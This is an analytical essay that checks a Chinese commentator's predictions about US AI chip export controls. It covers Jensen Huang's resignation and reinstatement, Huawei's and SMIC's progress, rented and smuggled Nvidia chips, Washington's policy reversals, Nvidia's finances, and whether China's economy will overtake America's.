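On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive. The resignation followed press reports about his private life and unproven allegations of a relationship with a Chinese spy and of chip smuggling through Singapore. Hu posted that evening that it was almost a "national security coup" against business. Less than an hour later he published a longer essay blaming American intelligence agencies and the political establishment. He was "almost certain" that the agencies had fed the story to the New York Times, but cited no evidence. He thought the calls for Huang's resignation reflected a shared wish among Western elites to contain China's technological rise, and that a white chief executive would probably have lasted longer.

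Huang had argued for selling China weakened AI chips because this would keep it dependent on Nvidia and reduce its determination to develop its own. In the essay, Hu called this a clever scheme that Trump had accepted, while more radical politicians wanted to cut China off completely. Hu thus treated both selling weakened chips and refusing to sell any as ways to contain China.

There is good evidence for the first kind. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, report that Huang and David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, defended the H200 sales partly by arguing that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American software. But if bans and sales both count as containment, nobody can test Hu's theory by what Washington allows. It can only be tested against what American officials say they want, which varies by official.

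Hu's earlier difficulty with self-reliance became more acute. He noted that many people in China wanted to stop buying Nvidia chips because they believed Chinese processors would then improve faster, and that 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import permits. If those people are right, the American hardliners are helping China. Hu did not discuss the disadvantages of going without the chips. Participants in the Chinese debate that Wang and Delach describe are more open about them. Supporters of buying the chips say that without them Chinese firms will train their models more slowly and fall behind. Opponents reply that Washington can cut off supplies again at any time, as it did with the less powerful H20 in April 2025, and that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when they most need them.

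Hu ended the essay by lamenting Huang's ruin. He wrote that when the whole American state machine sets out to bring down the head of a leading company, it is sure to win. But Huang had his job back eleven days after resigning, with Trump's support, according to Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持* (2026) ("Trump changes his tune and may withdraw support"). He was still in political trouble, as Congress questioned him for about 15 hours over three days in early December and Trump said he might change his mind. Still, a united state machine would hardly have let him return. Hu's essay had described a president and a commerce secretary who were open to selling China chips and a Congress full of people who were not, and he overlooked that division when he declared Huang finished.

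## Did the controls fail and backfire, as Hu said they would?

Hu's larger claims about the chip controls take longer to check than his verdict on Huang. He rarely said what would prove them right or wrong, so checking each one means first choosing a standard.

### Did the controls restrain China?

In October 2022 Hu denied that American measures had put "material restraints" on China's development, and in August 2026 he called the chip strategy a failure. A strict test of these claims for the chip industry is whether Chinese companies can get roughly the chips they would have had without the controls. A more lenient test is whether they can build competitive products despite a shortage of chips.

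Huawei was short of chips for years. Its reported revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020, the year it lost TSMC as a supplier, to 637 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came from selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor, but Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get enough chips for it. By 2024 revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, slightly below the peak. Losing more than a quarter of its sales in a year was a material restraint on Huawei, but not a permanent one.

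The recovery became visible in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made its main processor with a 7-nanometre process. CSIS had thought the October 2022 rules threatened even SMIC's older 14-nanometre line, so this chip is the best single piece of evidence for Hu's view. But the phone does not show that China could manage alone, because SMIC relied on imported lithography machines and the phone also contained memory from SK hynix, which said it no longer did business with Huawei and opened an investigation. The processor was also less advanced than the 3-nanometre chip in the phone Apple released a month later.

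A phone needs one main processor, but training a large AI model can take tens of thousands of chips, so quantity matters as much as quality. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. McGuire supports the controls and was arguing against the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. But the analysis includes a scenario that is deliberately generous to Huawei, with twice the output of the main estimate:

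| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, main estimate | Huawei chips, generous estimate | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, generous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025. Based on the two companies' published plans, they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

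These are forecasts, and they leave out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's in-house chip unit. But even on the generous estimate for 2026, China would reach half of Nvidia's output only if those designers together produced more than ten times as much computing power as Huawei. Some of Huawei's supply also came from outside China. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei's AI processors in 2023 and 2024.

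Hu has a better case on the lenient test. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American models. If the controls were meant to keep China from competing seriously in AI, they had not succeeded when Hu wrote his August post.

However, many Chinese developers also used Nvidia chips, which they rented in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The rules allowed this until November 2026. Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

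The same article reports that Z.AI, a rival, has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Chips are only part of the reason. American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In late November, however, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design that, it says, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

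Smuggling was another source of chips. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath on 1 December 2026, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, described a clearer admission, saying Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

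Huang maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the affair, had not diverted any chips. He could not say how many Nvidia had sold it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall". His testimony makes it hard to deny that smuggling happened, but does not show how much.

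Rented and smuggled chips support Hu's conclusion, because if Chinese developers could get American chips anyway, the controls restrained them less than Washington hoped. But the chips also undermine his explanation, because the success of developers who used them is poor evidence that China had outgrown its need for American technology.

The November rule on overseas data centres is starting to separate the two. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of it, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive told investors that the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports both statements and adds that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow.

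Hu was wrong that the controls imposed no material restraint, at least on chips. His later claim that they had failed to keep China out of the AI race was reasonable when he made it in August 2026, but it is less secure now because it depended partly on a loophole that Washington has since begun to close.

### Did the US run out of moves?

Washington has announced at least six large expansions of the controls since Hu wrote in October 2022 that it was "running out of moves". Three remain largely in force: the October 2023 and December 2024 packages and the November 2026 rule. Japan and the Netherlands, home to major makers of chipmaking machines, also introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

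The US government dropped, reversed or suspended the other three. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then in November suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

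By December the US government was approving sales of the H200, which went further than a reversal because that chip had never been legal to sell to China. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which the government had banned in April.

China's control of rare earths helps explain the retreat. American officials linked the H20 reversal to rare earth negotiations, and Washington shelved the September rule after Beijing threatened much tighter limits on exports of the minerals. This fits Hu's August 2026 claim that China had forced the Trump administration to compromise. But Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the chip sales, so Chinese pressure was not the only cause.

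Washington's approval did not bring many H200s into China either. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

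AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter, or fewer than 100,000 chips if each cost at least $25,000. McGuire had modelled exports of three million in 2026.

Hu was wrong about America running out of moves. Four years later, Washington was still finding restrictions that hurt. For example, TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after new US rules closed a route to its best factories, and is generally steering them towards much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. It would have been more accurate to say that some moves would become too expensive to keep up. After that had happened, Hu came close to saying so in 2026.

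### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Hu has called for self-reliance since 2018, but he was not alone in predicting that American pressure would speed it up. The Global Times made a similar argument about ZTE, and some American analysts predicted in 2019 that cutting off Huawei would accelerate China's chip programme. Because the view was common, Hu would not deserve credit for unusual foresight if it turned out to be right.

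The prediction requires more than growth in the Chinese chip industry. Chinese firms must have progressed faster than they would have without the controls.

China's AI chip companies have grown. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, had revenue of 2.88 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. In June 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's market for AI servers would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expected Chinese chip companies' share to rise from 46% to 56%, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%.

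The November 2026 rule has given Chinese chip suppliers more customers. Sources quoted by AsiaOne say Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle on an amount.

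But market share can mislead, because domestic suppliers' share rises when foreign chips disappear, even if those suppliers make no more chips than before. Buyers may then end up with less computing power overall. The people who described the new budgets also said Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output. Industry executives and analysts warned that relying on Chinese chips could slow the development of AI models.

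Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. The government started a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan set ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. Cambricon was founded in 2016. All of this came before the ZTE ban, so some of the later progress would have happened anyway. China's own policy accounts for another part of it. In 2025, after Washington had allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy the chip, and in 2026 they kept most H200s out of the mainland.

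McGuire dismissed Beijing's refusal of the H20 as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. Washington then approved a better chip, and Beijing still admitted very few, which suggests that it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. But it may have been holding out for something better still, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Either way, Beijing might have been more willing to accept foreign chips if Washington had not shown that it could cut them off at short notice.

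The controls probably affected demand most, by giving Chinese chip designers the demanding customers that Sheehan said Chinese suppliers had lacked. Huang made a similar argument in his written statement to Congress, which *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports as saying that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the spending plans of Tencent and Alibaba support his argument.

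Manufacturing is different, because the controls also keep out the machines that Chinese factories need to improve. In late 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC's new process improved on its original 7-nanometre one but still fell short of the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. Hu's prediction looks right for chip design and sales but remains unproven for production, where China's shortage is most serious.

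### Did American companies pay?

The argument that the controls would cost American companies money came mainly from the Global Times. Hu threatened Apple, Qualcomm and others with punishment by Beijing, which is different from losing sales because of Washington's own rules.

Nvidia has lost much of its business in China. The H20 licence requirement left it with chips it could not sell, and it took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter ending April 2025. McGuire writes that China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue before the controls. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that sales there were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of revenue, and that Nvidia has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

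NVIDIA has nonetheless thrived. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. At that rate, the H20 charge equals less than a week's profit.

One reason is that Nvidia has struggled to make enough chips even for its American customers. When it cannot sell a chip to China, it can often use the capacity to make one for another customer, so its overall loss is smaller than the business it lost in China. This would change if demand elsewhere weakened. Nvidia could also lose sales later if Chinese developers get used to Huawei's software and keep using it after the controls end.

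The paper was right that American companies would lose sales, but the cost to Nvidia has been small so far. The loss has affected American policy more than Nvidia's accounts, since the company's lobbying helped win the H20 and H200 decisions.

### Will China's economy overtake America's by 2032?

In October 2022, Hu said China might pass the US in total GDP within ten years. He was describing an American fear rather than making a firm forecast, and the ten years do not end until 2032.

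So far the gap has widened. At market exchange rates, China's GDP fell from roughly 76% of America's in 2021 to about 70% in 2022, so the gap was already widening when Hu wrote. By 2025 the figure was about 64%. To catch up in 2032, China's GDP in dollars would have to grow between six and seven percentage points a year faster than America's. If the US economy grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, China's would need to grow by about 12% in dollars. In 2025 it grew by about 4% in yuan, also before adjusting for inflation. A stronger yuan would help by raising the dollar value of China's output, but it would have to rise a long way.

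Measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for China's lower prices, China's economy overtook America's about ten years ago and is now roughly 30% larger. Hu cannot have meant that measure, because he wrote about China overtaking the US as something that had yet to happen.

His forecast could still come true, but that looks unlikely. The gap has widened mainly because of American inflation, a strong dollar in 2022, and China's property slump and falling prices. These have little to do with chips, so the widening gap doesn't show that the export controls worked.
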